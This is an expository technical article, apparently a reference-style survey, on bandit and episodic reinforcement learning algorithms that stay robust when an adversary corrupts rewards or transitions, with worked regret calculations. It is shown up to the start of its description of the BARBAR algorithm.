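# Corruption-robust bandit and reinforcement learning algorithms and their regret bounds

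## Bandits, Markov decision processes and regret

Corruption-robust bandit and reinforcement learning algorithms learn by trial and error even when an adversary falsifies part of the feedback. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, picks actions, collects rewards and adjusts its later picks. A bandit problem is the simplest case, in which the learner faces the same choice repeatedly and each pick affects only the reward it earns. The adversary may alter some of the rewards before the learner sees them or, where actions have lasting effects, alter what happens next. Researchers judge a learner by its regret, the reward it missed by not making the best fixed choice throughout, and study how fast regret must grow with the amount of falsification.

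Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, trace bandit theory to William Thompson's 1933 work on clinical trials, where a doctor must treat the next patient while still finding out which treatment works. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) introduced the corrupted version in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, where most rewards are drawn from fixed probability distributions and an adversary changes the rest. Their results, like nearly all later ones, are comparisons with what a learner achieves on uncorrupted data, so this section starts with the uncorrupted theory.

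### Choosing an advertisement

A website has ten ads and room to show one. For each visitor, the site picks an ad and records whether the visitor clicks. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) uses this as one of its standard examples. Each ad is an arm, each visitor is a round, and the reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. There are K arms and T rounds. In the basic model, called the stochastic model, arm a has a fixed mean reward μ(a), here the probability of a click, and each reward is an independent draw. The site doesn't learn whether the visitor would have clicked on any of the other nine ads. This restriction, called bandit feedback, makes the problem hard because the site can learn about an ad only by showing it.

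The gap of arm a is Δ(a) = μ* − μ(a), where μ* is the highest mean. As a running example, suppose the best of ten ads draws a click from 50 per cent of visitors and each of the other nine from 40 per cent, so each of the nine has a gap of 0.1. Real click rates are far lower, but round numbers keep the arithmetic short.

Regret is the reward the best fixed arm would have earned minus the reward the learner earned, summed over all rounds:

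Regret = max over a of Σₜ rₜ(a) − Σₜ rₜ(aₜ),

where rₜ(a) is the reward of arm a in round t and aₜ is the arm the learner played. Pseudo-regret replaces realised rewards by their means:

Pseudo-regret = Σₜ (μ* − μ(aₜ)) = Σₐ Δ(a) · n(a),

where n(a) counts the plays of arm a. The right-hand form is the one that proofs use. To bound pseudo-regret, it is enough to show that the learner seldom plays arms with large gaps.

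The two quantities can differ a good deal. Suppose two ads have the same click rate, one half, so every choice has zero pseudo-regret. Over a million visitors, the ad that happens to get more clicks would exceed its expected total by about 280 clicks on average. Regret in the strict sense includes this excess, although the learner could not have foreseen it. Such fluctuations grow like √T, whereas pseudo-regret can grow as slowly as log T, so Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prefer pseudo-regret for random rewards. Many papers on stochastic bandits bound pseudo-regret and simply call it regret. When rewards have no fixed means, pseudo-regret compares the learner's expected total with that of the arm whose expected total is highest.

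### Three standard learners

A greedy learner, which tries each arm once and then always chooses the one with the highest average reward, can settle permanently on a suboptimal arm. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives a two-arm example. Arm 1 always gives a reward of 1/2, while arm 2 gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. With probability 1/4, the first trial of arm 2 gives 0, so the learner never tries it again and loses an expected 1/4 per round from then on.

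UCB, for "upper confidence bound", fixes this by giving arms a bonus for uncertainty. In the form Slivkins presents, the learner first plays each arm once. For each arm a, it then tracks the average reward and a confidence radius √(2 ln T / n(a)), which shrinks as the number of plays n(a) grows. In every round it plays the arm with the highest sum of average and radius. An arm's sum can be high because its average reward is high or because the learner has hardly tried it, and either is a good reason to play it.

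The proof assumes that every true mean lies within its radius of the observed average, an assumption that fails with probability at most 2/T². The winning arm's sum is then at least the best arm's sum, which is at least μ*. The winning arm's sum is also at most its true mean plus twice its radius. So the gap of any arm the learner plays is at most twice its current radius, and solving for n(a) shows that the learner plays an arm with gap Δ at most about 8 ln T / Δ² times. In the running example with a million visitors, ln T is 13.8, and each inferior ad gets at most about 11,000 showings. Each showing loses 0.1 of a click on average, so the guarantee is at most about 1,100 lost clicks per inferior ad.

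Arm elimination uses the same confidence radii but plays all surviving arms in rotation. When the upper end of one arm's interval (average plus radius) falls below the lower end of another's (average minus radius), the learner permanently drops the weaker arm. Because two arms with overlapping intervals cannot be far apart, each inferior arm is played at most 32 ln T / Δ² times, or about 44,000 showings per inferior ad. This limit has a worse constant than UCB's but the same dependence on T and Δ. Dropping an arm permanently carries almost no risk with uncorrupted rewards, but it is a weakness when rewards are corrupted.

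Exp3, short for "exponential weights for exploration and exploitation", drops the assumption of fixed click rates. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi picture a rigged casino whose owner sets every machine's payout by hand in each round. Against such an owner any deterministic learner is lost, since the owner can work out the next pick and make it the bad one, and they give a sequence of payouts that forces a regret of at least T/2. Exp3 therefore chooses at random:

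1. It draws an arm from its current probabilities, which start out equal.
2. It converts the reward into a loss (1 minus the reward) and divides the loss by the probability with which it had drawn that arm. Every other arm gets an estimated loss of zero for the round.
3. It adds these estimates to a running total L(a) for each arm and sets the new probabilities in proportion to exp(−η L(a)), where η is a small learning rate.

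The learner sees an arm's loss only when it draws that arm, which happens with probability p, so dividing by p in step 2 makes the estimate correct on average. For T = 1,000,000 and K = 10, the recommended η is about 0.0007. If an ad had a one-in-ten chance of appearing and drew no click, its estimated loss is 10 and its weight falls by about 0.7 per cent. A single observation changes Exp3's weights only slightly, whereas a few bad draws can make the greedy learner abandon an arm permanently.

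### The clean rates

Papers state regret bounds in asymptotic notation. Regret is O(f) if, once the problem is large enough, it is at most a constant times f, where the constant does not depend on T. It is Ω(f) if it is at least a positive constant times f, and Θ(f) if both hold. Õ(f) is O(f) with logarithmic factors also ignored. An upper bound, O or Õ, describes one algorithm. The lower bounds of most interest apply to every algorithm, and when one matches an algorithm's upper bound, the best possible rate is known.

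Without corruption, the benchmark for stochastic rewards is regret of about ln T / Δ for each suboptimal arm, which UCB and elimination both achieve up to constants. No sensible learner can improve on the ln T dependence. A theorem of Lai and Robbins, which Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove for yes-or-no rewards, shows that each suboptimal arm adds regret of at least about ln T times Δ/kl, where the Kullback–Leibler divergence kl measures how easily the two arms' reward distributions can be told apart. If the best ad is clicked 50 per cent of the time and an inferior one 40 per cent, this lower bound is about 69 lost clicks per inferior ad, while UCB guarantees at most 1,100.

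The ln T / Δ rate grows without limit as the gaps shrink, but playing an arm with a tiny gap loses little reward, so the worst case is an intermediate gap. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, point to the standard hard instance, where every gap equals √(K/T). For a million rounds and ten arms, that is 0.0032. At least one arm gets no more than 100,000 plays, too few to tell a 50 per cent coin reliably from a 50.3 per cent coin, so the learner may well miss the better arm for most of the rounds and lose about T · √(K/T) = √(KT). This lower bound also holds for adversarial rewards, because an adversary can draw rewards at random. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove it with a constant of 1/20. They also describe MOSS, an algorithm that attains √(KT) up to a constant on stochastic rewards by using a slightly different confidence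 radius.

When there are very many arms, a regret of √(KT) is too large, and the learner needs structure it can exploit. In a linear bandit, each arm is described by d numbers, its features, and its mean reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. Playing one arm therefore gives information about all the others. The benchmark regret is d√T up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of arms. With ten thousand ads, ten features per ad and a million rounds, √(KT) is 100,000 and d√T is 10,000.

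| Rate (T = 1,000,000; K = 10) | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic, all nine gaps 0.1 | sum of ln T / Δ | about 1,240 (138 per arm) |
| Worst case | √(KT) | about 3,160 |
| Exp3 on any rewards, constant included | √(2KT ln K) | about 6,790 |
| UCB in the worst case, constant dropped | √(KT ln T) | about 11,750 |
| Linear bandit with d = 10 | d√T | 10,000 |

For comparison, picking ads at random in the running example loses 90,000 clicks. The guarantee in the Exp3 row grows like √T even when the rewards are random throughout, whereas a UCB learner's regret would grow only logarithmically in T if there were large gaps between the arms' average rewards.

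Some regret guarantees hold on average, and others hold "with high probability", meaning that the regret stays under the bound with probability at least 1 − δ, for a δ the user picks, over the randomness of the rewards, the learner and any adversary. A smaller δ raises the bound only slightly, because δ usually enters through a logarithm. Foster and Rakhlin's bound for UCB is of order √(KT ln(KT/δ)), and reducing δ from one in a hundred to one in a million raises it by about 20 per cent. Setting δ = 1/T gives a bound on expected regret, since the failures then add at most one unit on average. The bound for Exp3 in the table covers only pseudo-regret. Exp3 divides by small probabilities, which makes its loss estimates vary widely. A modified version, Exp3.P, has a high-probability bound of 5.15 √(KT ln(K/δ)) on the regret itself, about 42,800 for δ = 0.01.

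### When actions have consequences

An ad that annoys the visitor may spoil the next chance of a click. To describe this one needs a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which actions yield rewards and also change the state in which the learner takes its next action. In the episodic form, play proceeds in T episodes of H steps each, with S states and A actions. (Papers usually write K for the number of episodes; here K stays with arms.) At step h the learner sees state s, takes action a, earns a reward r_h(s, a) between 0 and 1, and moves to a next state with probabilities P_h(· | s, a) that it does not know. A policy π is a rule that names an action for every state and step. Its value function V_h^π(s) is the total reward it expects to collect from step h to the end of the episode, starting in s. The best achievable value V* satisfies the Bellman equation

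V*_h(s) = max over a of [ r_h(s, a) + Σ P_h(s′ | s, a) V*_{h+1}(s′) ], with V*_{H+1} = 0,

where the sum runs over possible next states s′. Someone who knows the rewards and probabilities can solve it backwards from the last step.

Suppose a website shows a reader either an ad or an article at each of three steps, and the reader is either engaged or bored. With an engaged reader, an ad gives a reward of 0.6 but leaves the reader bored half the time, while an article gives 0.4 and keeps the reader engaged. With a bored reader, an ad gives 0.1 and the reader stays bored, while an article gives nothing but makes the reader engaged again half the time. At the last step, the site should show an ad in either state, so the values are 0.6 (engaged) and 0.1 (bored). At the second step, an ad to an engaged reader has value 0.6 + ½ · 0.6 + ½ · 0.1 = 0.95, and an article has value 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0. The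 article is also better for a bored reader, with value 0.35 against 0.2. At the first step, with an engaged reader, the article has value 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 and the ad 1.275. The best policy for a reader who starts engaged is therefore to show two articles and then an ad, for a value of 1.4, compared with 1.175 for showing only ads.

Regret over episodes is the sum of these shortfalls, Σₜ [V*₁(s₁ᵗ) − V₁^{πᵗ}(s₁ᵗ)], where πᵗ is the policy in episode t and s₁ᵗ is that episode's starting state. If every visit starts in the engaged state, the site that only shows ads has a regret of 0.225 per visit, or 225,000 over a million visits. With H = 1 and a single state, this definition reduces to the bandit's pseudo-regret.

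The standard learner for this problem, UCBVI, extends the idea of UCB. Before each episode, it estimates the transition probabilities from past visits and adds to each reward a bonus that shrinks with the number of visits to that state and action. It then solves the Bellman equation backwards with these estimates and the increased rewards, and follows the resulting policy. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the benchmark rate as √(H³SAT) up to logarithms, which is about 10,400 for the two-state reader and a million visits. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the lower bound as the smaller of √(H³SAT) and HT, the largest possible regret, and presents an algorithm that matches it up to logarithms for any number of episodes.

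*Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026) works out the logarithmic factors that Õ hides in the regret bounds of known algorithms. UCBVI's bound has an extra factor of ln T, and the bound of a later algorithm, Euler, has an extra factor of (ln T)³, which is about 2,600 for a million episodes. The paper's variant of UCBVI is the first whose expected regret is O(√(H³SAT)), with no logarithmic factor, once the number of episodes is large enough.

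Linear structure helps in MDPs as it does in bandits. For MDPs that are linear in d features, *A Unifying View of Optimism in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists a regret of Õ(Hd√T) for the ELEANOR algorithm, where T counts steps rather than episodes. At H = 1 this matches the d√T regret of linear bandits. ELEANOR has to solve a complex optimisation problem in every episode. LSVI-UCB is simpler and avoids this, but has a larger regret of Õ(√(d³H³T)).

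### Why falsified feedback matters

All of these rates assume that click data is genuine, which is often untrue in online advertising. Lykouris and colleagues use click fraud as their main example: a bot repeatedly makes searches that bring up a competitor's ad and never clicks on it, making the ad's click rate look very low. Restaurant recommendations can be distorted by rivals' fake reviews, and sometimes without malice, as when construction next door spoils a good restaurant for a few months. In each case, most of the data is still honest and random. UCB and elimination achieve low regret by judging an arm on a small share of the rounds, mostly early ones, so an adversary who corrupts those few observations can leave the learner with regret proportional to T. Exp3 is much more robust, but it gives up the logarithmic rate that mostly honest data ought to allow.

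## Who corrupts what, when, and how the corruption is counted

How much damage an adversary can do with a given amount of falsification depends mainly on whether it acts before or after the learner picks an arm. One round of a corrupted bandit runs as follows:

1. The learner sets a probability for each arm, based on what it has observed so far.
2. Each arm produces a random reward from its fixed distribution.
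3. A weak adversary acts at this point. It knows the learner's past choices, the current probabilities and the new rewards, and it may change the reward of any arm.
4. The learner draws an arm from its probabilities.
5. A strong adversary acts at this point. It knows which arm the learner drew and what reward that arm produced, and it may change that reward.
6. The learner observes the reward of its arm, with any change, and nothing else.

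Each problem has only one of the two adversaries. The protocol is that of Lykouris and colleagues if step 5 is removed, and that of Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) if step 3 is removed. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, the 2024 paper, calls the strong adversary's interference an "attack" and uses "corruption" only for the weak adversary's.

The names vary between papers. Wang and colleagues call the weak adversary "medium" and use "weak" for an adversary that fixes all its changes before the first round. *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (Ito, 2021) calls corruption at step 5 "targeted" and corruption at step 3 "oblivious", although the adversary at step 3 knows the learner's probabilities. It is safest to classify an adversary by what it knows when it acts. In *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026),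 for example, the adversary may know the learner's policy and the whole history but not the current action, so it is a weak adversary.

### An arm played once in a hundred rounds

Suppose a site now favours ad B and shows ad A with probability 1/100 to keep checking it. A's true click rate is 50 per cent. Over a million visitors, the site shows A about 10,000 times and records about 5,000 clicks. An adversary wants A to look worthless and can erase 5,000 clicks.

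A strong adversary waits until the site shows A and the visitor clicks, then erases the click. Its budget is large enough to do this every time, so A's recorded click rate is zero.

A weak adversary must choose which rounds to corrupt before it knows which ad the site will show. If it erases A's click in 5,000 rounds, the site shows A in only about 50 of them, and A's recorded click rate falls from 50 per cent to 49.5 per cent. To bring that rate down to zero, the adversary would have to erase A's click for all 500,000 visitors who would have clicked, a hundred times as many.

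The same factor appears in algorithms such as Exp3, which divide each observed loss by the probability of having drawn the arm. Di and Gu (2026) explain in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* that a strong adversary can wait to corrupt until the learner draws a rare arm. Each unit of corruption then shifts the estimate by 1/p, where p is the arm's probability, which is a shift of 100 for ad A. A weak adversary's unit also shifts the estimate by 100 if the learner draws A, but this happens only once in a hundred rounds, so the average shift is 1.

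Some attacks need even less total corruption because they drive the learner away from the arm they corrupt. Wang and colleagues describe a strong adversary that lowers the best arm's reward below the second-best arm's mean whenever the learner plays the best arm. Many learners soon stop playing it, so the total corruption may grow only like log T, or like a power of T with exponent below 1, depending on the algorithm. A weak adversary has to lower the best arm's reward in all T rounds for the same effect.

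A weak adversary is at a disadvantage to a strong one only if the learner randomises. UCB picks its arm by a fixed rule, so a weak adversary can predict the next arm and corrupt only that arm's reward. Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, use this to prove that deterministic learners for linear bandits can do no better against a weak adversary than against a strong one.

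### Adding up the corruption

The corruption changes arm a's reward in round t by cₜ(a). In that round, sₜ is the size of the change to the reward of the arm the learner played, and mₜ is the size of the largest change to any arm's reward. The following ten-round example has two arms and no randomness in the clean rewards, to keep the arithmetic short.

| Round | Clean reward of A | Clean reward of B | Change to A | Change to B | Arm played | Reward observed | sₜ | mₜ |
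|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0 | B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0 | A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.2 | B | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 to 10, each | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | B | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The learner is the greedy one from the earlier two-arm example. After two rounds, B's average is 0.5 and A's is 0.2, so the learner never returns to A. Liu and colleagues list five measures of total corruption from the literature:

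| Measure | Formula | Value for the ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| C, the strong measure | Σ sₜ | 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 |
| C∞, the weak measure | Σ mₜ | 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.0 |
| C_sq, squared | √(T Σ sₜ²) | √(10 × 0.20) ≈ 1.41 |
| C_sq,∞, squared, largest change | √(T Σ mₜ²) | √(10 × 0.36) ≈ 1.90 |
| C_ms, uniform misspecification | T × largest mₜ | 10 × 0.4 = 4.0 |

C is at most C∞ and at most C_sq, both of these are at most C_sq,∞, and C_sq,∞ is at most C_ms. Replacing the played arm's change with the largest change never lowers the total. Replacing a plain sum with the squared form never lowers it either, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the two are equal when the corruption is the same in every round. Either C∞ or C_sq can be the smaller one. C∞ is smaller in the example, but C_sq would be zero if the learner had never played a corrupted arm.

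Uniform misspecification describes a model that is slightly wrong in every round, with no adversary involved. If a linear model of click rates is off by 0.01 for every ad in every round, all five measures equal 10,000 over a million rounds. The measures differ when corruption is concentrated in a few rounds. If one reward in a million rounds is changed by 1, then C = 1, C_sq = 1,000 and C_ms = 1,000,000. A regret bound that grows with C is therefore a much stronger guarantee against occasional fraud than a bound of similar form in C_sq or C_ms.

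Some papers count corrupted rounds. By this count, the ten rounds contain three units of corruption. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) uses this measure for contextual bandits, where the learner sees information about each visitor before choosing. Its adversary may falsify both that information and the rewards. If the adversary changes only rewards, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the number of corrupted rounds is at least C∞.

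Papers also differ on whether they count changes to the actual rewards, as Lykouris and colleagues do, or to their expected values, as Ito does. Suppose an ad has a 50 per cent click rate, and an adversary replaces each visitor's response with a fresh draw at the same rate. About half of the recorded responses change, but their expected value does not, and the learner's data is as good as before.

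### One adversary, two ways of charging it

Liu and colleagues show that the difference between the strong and weak adversaries can be expressed entirely by how corruption is measured. In what they call the adversary-adaptivity view, the adversary corrupts only the arm the learner plays, and the strong adversary decides after seeing that arm while the weak one decides before. In the corruption-measure view, every adversary chooses a change for each arm before the learner plays, and only the measure of corruption differs.

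We can pass from the first view to the second because a strong adversary's choice in a round is a function of the history and the arm played. Before the draw, the adversary can evaluate this function for every arm and write down the results, such as "if the learner plays A, subtract 0.4; if it plays B, do nothing." After the draw, it applies the entry for the arm played. The learner observes exactly what it would have observed, and the corruption carried out is sₜ, so the total is C. Conversely, an adversary that fixes such a list in advance can act as a strong adversary by applying the entry for the arm played.

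In the first view, a weak adversary must set a limit on its change before the arm is drawn, and the limit applies to every arm. This is equivalent to writing a list of changes, one per arm, in which no entry exceeds the limit. The corruption counted for the round is the largest entry, mₜ, and the sum of mₜ over all rounds is C∞.

In the rare-ad example, both adversaries can erase A's click whenever there is one. The corruption totals 5,000 under C, which counts the change only when the site shows A, and 500,000 under C∞. A regret bound in terms of C therefore holds against a strong adversary, and one in terms of C∞ holds against a weak adversary. Since C is never larger than C∞, a bound in C also gives a bound in C∞ with the same constants, but a bound in C∞ does not give one in C. In linear bandits, the best possible dependence on the two quantities differs by a factor that grows with the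 number of features.

### Knowing the budget

Some algorithms take the total corruption, or an upper bound on it, as an input. Di and Gu assume that the learner knows C, and the main algorithm of Liu and colleagues uses C or C∞ to decide how large a difference in estimated rewards justifies dropping an action. Agnostic algorithms receive no such input, and their regret bounds depend on the corruption that actually occurred. Gupta and colleagues treat this corruption as a random variable because the adversary reacts to random rewards and to the learner's random choices.

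Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, note that an algorithm set for a high level of corruption is robust but incurs extra regret even when the data is clean, while one set for a low level can fail if the true level is higher. The agnostic case, where the algorithm isn't told the corruption level, is the realistic one because that level is usually unknown in practice. Going from known to unknown corruption raises regret by only a logarithmic factor against a weak adversary, but by considerably more against a strong one.

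### A total budget and a fixed fraction

Robust statistics usually measures corruption as a rate. In Peter Huber's 1964 contamination model, each sample comes from the true distribution with probability 1 − ε and from an arbitrary distribution with probability ε. *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* (2020) applies this to contextual bandits, with a biased coin flip in every round deciding whether the adversary may interfere. *What You See May Not Be What You Get* (2019) lets the adversary choose which rewards to falsify, as long as at most a fraction ε of each arm's observations are false at any time. The ten rounds above break this rule for every ε below 1/2, since after round 3 the only observation of A and one of the two observations of B are false.

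The distinction from a total budget matters most when there is a lot of data. Suppose an adversary can change rewards by a total of 1,000 over a million rounds. It can move an arm's average over n plays by at most 1,000/n, so once the learner has played two arms more than 10,000 times each, the adversary can no longer hide a gap of 0.1 between them. The same holds for any budget that grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, if the learner plays each arm often enough.

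Corrupting a fixed fraction ε of the observations can cause an error that more data does not remove. Suppose two ads have true click rates of 50 and 40 per cent, and ε is 0.1. The uncorrupted data contribute 45 percentage points to the first ad's recorded click rate and 36 to the second's. If the corrupted observations show clicks 5 per cent of the time for the first ad and 95 per cent for the second, both ads have a recorded rate of 45.5 per cent. More visitors won't help distinguish the ads, so any learner must lose a constant amount per round under one of the two possible orderings.

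At ε = 0.05, the first ad's recorded rate cannot fall below 47.5 per cent and the second's cannot rise above 43, so the learner can still find the better ad. *Bandits Corrupted by Nature* (2022) calls the gap that remains after contamination the corrupted gap, and the regret bound for its algorithm, HuberUCB, depends on this gap instead of the original one. *CRIMED* (Agrawal, Mathieu and colleagues, 2023) also studies random contamination with no limit on the size of the false rewards. A single enormous value can then ruin an ordinary average, so the total change in rewards would be of little use as a measure of corruption.

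A bound written for a total budget still applies when rewards are bounded, but it may be too weak to be useful. With a contamination rate of 10 per cent over a million rounds, C can reach 100,000. A regret bound that adds C then allows a loss of 100,000 clicks, more than the 90,000 lost by picking ads at random in the ten-ad example.

### Clean and corrupted regret

When an adversary corrupts the rewards, regret can be computed from the rewards before corruption (clean regret) or after it (corrupted regret). Gupta and colleagues bound the pseudo-regret form of clean regret, while Lykouris and colleagues define regret on the corrupted rewards.

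Over the ten rounds, arm A earns 6.0 in clean rewards and the learner earns 5.1, so clean regret is 0.9. After corruption, A's total falls to 5.2, B's rises to 5.2, and the learner's total is 4.9, so corrupted regret is 0.3. The adversary's changes make the learner's mistake look smaller because A now appears no better than B.

The two kinds of regret differ by at most 2C∞, because corruption changes the total reward of any fixed arm by at most C∞ and the learner's own total by at most C, which is no larger than C∞. Ito states this bound as 2C because his C is the weak measure. If a strong adversary changes only the reward of the arm played in each round, the same argument gives 2C in the strong measure.

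Whether clean or corrupted regret is the right measure depends on what the adversary changed. Fake restaurant reviews change what a recommendation site observes but not how much customers enjoy their dinner, so clean regret is appropriate. Building work next door makes the dinner itself worse, and corrupted regret accounts for this. For click fraud, the choice may depend on billing. A platform that refunds advertisers for fraudulent clicks should use clean regret, while one that keeps the money earns the corrupted reward.

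The choice between corrupted and clean regret also affects how fast a bound appears to grow with corruption. Ito studies prediction with expert advice, a problem related to bandits in which the learner sees every arm's result after each round. For N arms and a gap of Δ, he proves a corrupted regret of order ln N/Δ + √(C ln N/Δ). With ten arms, a gap of 0.1 and C = 10,000, the square-root term is about 480 before constants. Converting to clean regret can add 2C, or 20,000. Ito's bound is still stronger because it implies the best earlier bound on clean regret, up to constants, and the earlier bound does not imply his. To compare a square-root dependence on C in one paper with a linear dependence in another, a reader has to know which regret each paper bounds.

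### Corrupted episodes

In a Markov decision process (MDP), an adversary can falsify the rewards, the transitions between states, or both. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) measures corruption by the number of corrupted episodes. A single nominal MDP governs every clean episode. Before each episode, the learner commits to a randomised policy, and the adversary, knowing that policy and the history, decides whether to corrupt the episode. If it does, it may substitute any starting distribution, transition probabilities and rewards. The adversary is weak in the sense used for bandits, because it moves before the learner draws its actions.

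This count ignores how large each change is. Wei and colleagues instead measure the change to the Bellman operator, the calculation that turns the values of the next states into the value of taking an action now. With rewards between 0 and 1, the corruption in episode t is

cₜ = max over s, a and V of | r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − rₜ(s, a) − Σ Pₜ(s′ | s, a) V(s′) |,

where the sums run over next states s′, rₜ and Pₜ are the corrupted rewards and transition probabilities, and V ranges over all functions that give each state a value between 0 and H. (The paper scales rewards down by H and multiplies by H afterwards, which comes to the same number.) The total is the sum of cₜ over the T episodes. If only rewards change, the terms with V cancel, and cₜ is the largest change to any reward. Treating the ten bandit rounds as ten one-step episodes therefore gives a total of 1.0, the same as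 C∞, while the number of corrupted episodes is three.

Corrupted transitions count for more than corrupted rewards. On the website whose reader is engaged or bored over H = 3 steps, cₜ is 0.6 if the adversary reduces the reward for showing an ad to an engaged reader from 0.6 to zero. If it instead makes an engaged reader bored after every article, cₜ is 3, because V may assign 3 to the engaged state and 0 to the bored one. The true optimal values of the two states differ by only 0.65 at the second step, but cₜ uses the worst case over V so that it also covers any wrong values the learner may hold while learning.

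Either count can be the smaller one. Changing every reward by 0.01 over a million episodes gives a million corrupted episodes but a Bellman total of 10,000, while the single falsified transition gives one corrupted episode and a Bellman total of 3.

Reward corruption is also easier to handle than transition corruption. Wei and colleagues point to algorithms that perform almost as well with rewards chosen arbitrarily in every episode as with fixed rewards, provided the transitions stay fixed. They cite earlier work showing that no learner can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T if an adversary can choose the transitions without limit as well. Any useful guarantee therefore requires a limit on the total corruption of the transitions.

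Regret in MDPs can also be measured with or without the corruption. Wei and colleagues measure it on the uncorrupted MDP. Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues measure it on the MDP in force in each episode, and bound it by the regret on the nominal MDP plus CH, where C is the number of corrupted episodes. The extra term is there because a learner can lose at most H in an episode. Their paper gives an example in which an adversary forces a loss of order H in every corrupted episode.

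## Multi-armed bandits with corrupted rewards

A few hundred falsified rewards can make arm elimination permanently drop the best arm. Suppose a site has a million visitors and two ads, A with a click rate of 50 per cent and B with 40 per cent. The learner alternates between the ads and uses the confidence radius √(2 ln T / n). An adversary erases every click on A, so A's average stays at zero while B's settles near 0.4. The learner drops A once the two radii add up to less than 0.4, after about 690 showings of each ad. By then the adversary has erased about 345 clicks. The learner shows B to all remaining visitors and ends with a regret of about 99,900 clicks.

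The number of showings before the learner drops A is proportional to ln T, while the regret is proportional to T. With a trillion visitors, the adversary needs to erase only about 690 clicks to cause a loss of 100 billion clicks. Lykouris and colleagues note that, in general, corrupting the first O(log T) rounds is enough to cause linear regret, because the learner never plays the dropped arm again and so cannot recover.

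An adversary needs even less corruption to defeat UCB, although UCB never formally drops an arm. After 173 showings of A without a recorded click, A's average plus its confidence radius is below 0.4. The same sum for B stays above 0.4 with high probability, so UCB does not return to A. The adversary has erased only about 86 clicks. Jun and others (2018) found that attacks using little corruption can steer standard learners.

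### Wider confidence intervals

A total corruption of C can move the average of n rewards by at most C/n, so a learner that knows C can add C/n to every confidence radius. Lykouris and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this learner never eliminates the best arm and eliminates each inferior arm after at most (36 ln(2KT/δ) + 6C)/Δ² plays. Only the rewards of played arms enter the averages, so the argument holds with the strong measure of C as well as with C∞.

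In the two-ad example, this adds 0.5 to each radius at the point where plain elimination would drop A, so A stays in the rotation. Once the adversary has used up its 345 erasures, A's average rises back towards 0.5. If we ignore chance fluctuations, the learner drops B after about 27,900 showings of each ad, and regret is about 2,800 clicks instead of 99,900.

Widening the intervals increases regret even when nobody attacks. On clean data, the learner shows B about 22,800 times before dropping it, compared with 11,100 times with ordinary intervals. In general, the learner keeps playing an inferior arm until C/n is well below the arm's gap Δ. This takes on the order of C/Δ plays, each of which adds Δ to the regret, so each inferior arm adds on the order of C and all of them together add on the order of KC.

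### A race between fast and slow layers

To avoid extra regret from guarding against corruption that never happens, Lykouris and colleagues run several copies of arm elimination, each with its own averages. Their simplest version uses two copies and assumes the learner knows C∞. In each round, the learner picks the slow copy with probability 1/C∞ and the fast copy otherwise. A weak adversary must choose its corruption before this draw, so the slow copy receives only about one unit of corruption on average. With probability at least 1 − δ, it receives at most ln(1/δ) + 3 units. The slow copy can therefore use confidence intervals only slightly wider than usual. If it drops an arm, the fast copy must drop that arm too.

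The full algorithm, the multi-layer active arm elimination race, does not need to know C∞. It has about log₂ T layers, and each round works as follows:

1. The learner draws layer ℓ with probability 2^−ℓ and gives any leftover probability to layer 1.
2. Among the arms still active in that layer, it plays the one that the layer has played least.
3. It updates that layer's average for the arm and leaves the other layers' averages alone.
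4. If the layer's intervals now show an arm to be inferior, the learner drops the arm from this layer and from every faster one. This is a global elimination.

If the drawn layer has no active arms left, the learner plays an active arm from the fastest layer that still has one. Layer 1 quickly narrows its active set to one arm but has no protection against corruption. Any layer ℓ with 2^ℓ ≥ C∞ receives a constant amount of corruption on average, and its later eliminations correct the mistakes of the faster layers.

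With probability at least 1 − δ, the race has a regret of

O( Σₐ [K · C∞ · ln(KT/δ) + ln T] · ln(KT/δ) / Δ(a) ),

where the sum runs over the inferior arms. Without corruption, this is UCB's rate with one extra factor of ln T. With corruption, the clean regret is multiplied by roughly KC∞, because the slow layers take so long to finish. The first layer that is slow enough to be reliable needs on the order of ln T / Δ² plays of an inferior arm before it can drop it. This layer gets only about one round in C∞, and it may be rotating through K arms, so those plays take about KC∞ ln T / Δ² rounds. Meanwhile, a misled fast layer may play that same inferior arm in nearly every round and lose Δ each time.

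For the two ads and 345 erased clicks, the first layer that is slow enough is layer 9, which gets one round in 512. It needs at least 11,000 plays of each ad, which takes about 11 million rounds, so the guarantee doesn't help a site with a million visitors.

The dilution also depends on the adversary being weak. Once the fast layers have eliminated A, only slower layers pull it, so a strong adversary can use its whole budget on the slow layers.

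### BARBAR

Gupta and colleagues replace the race with a single algorithm that never drops an arm. They call it BARBAR, for "Bandit Algorithm with Robustness: Bad Arms get Recourse". It works in epochs and keeps an estimated gap D(a) for each arm, which starts at 1. Epoch m goes as follows:

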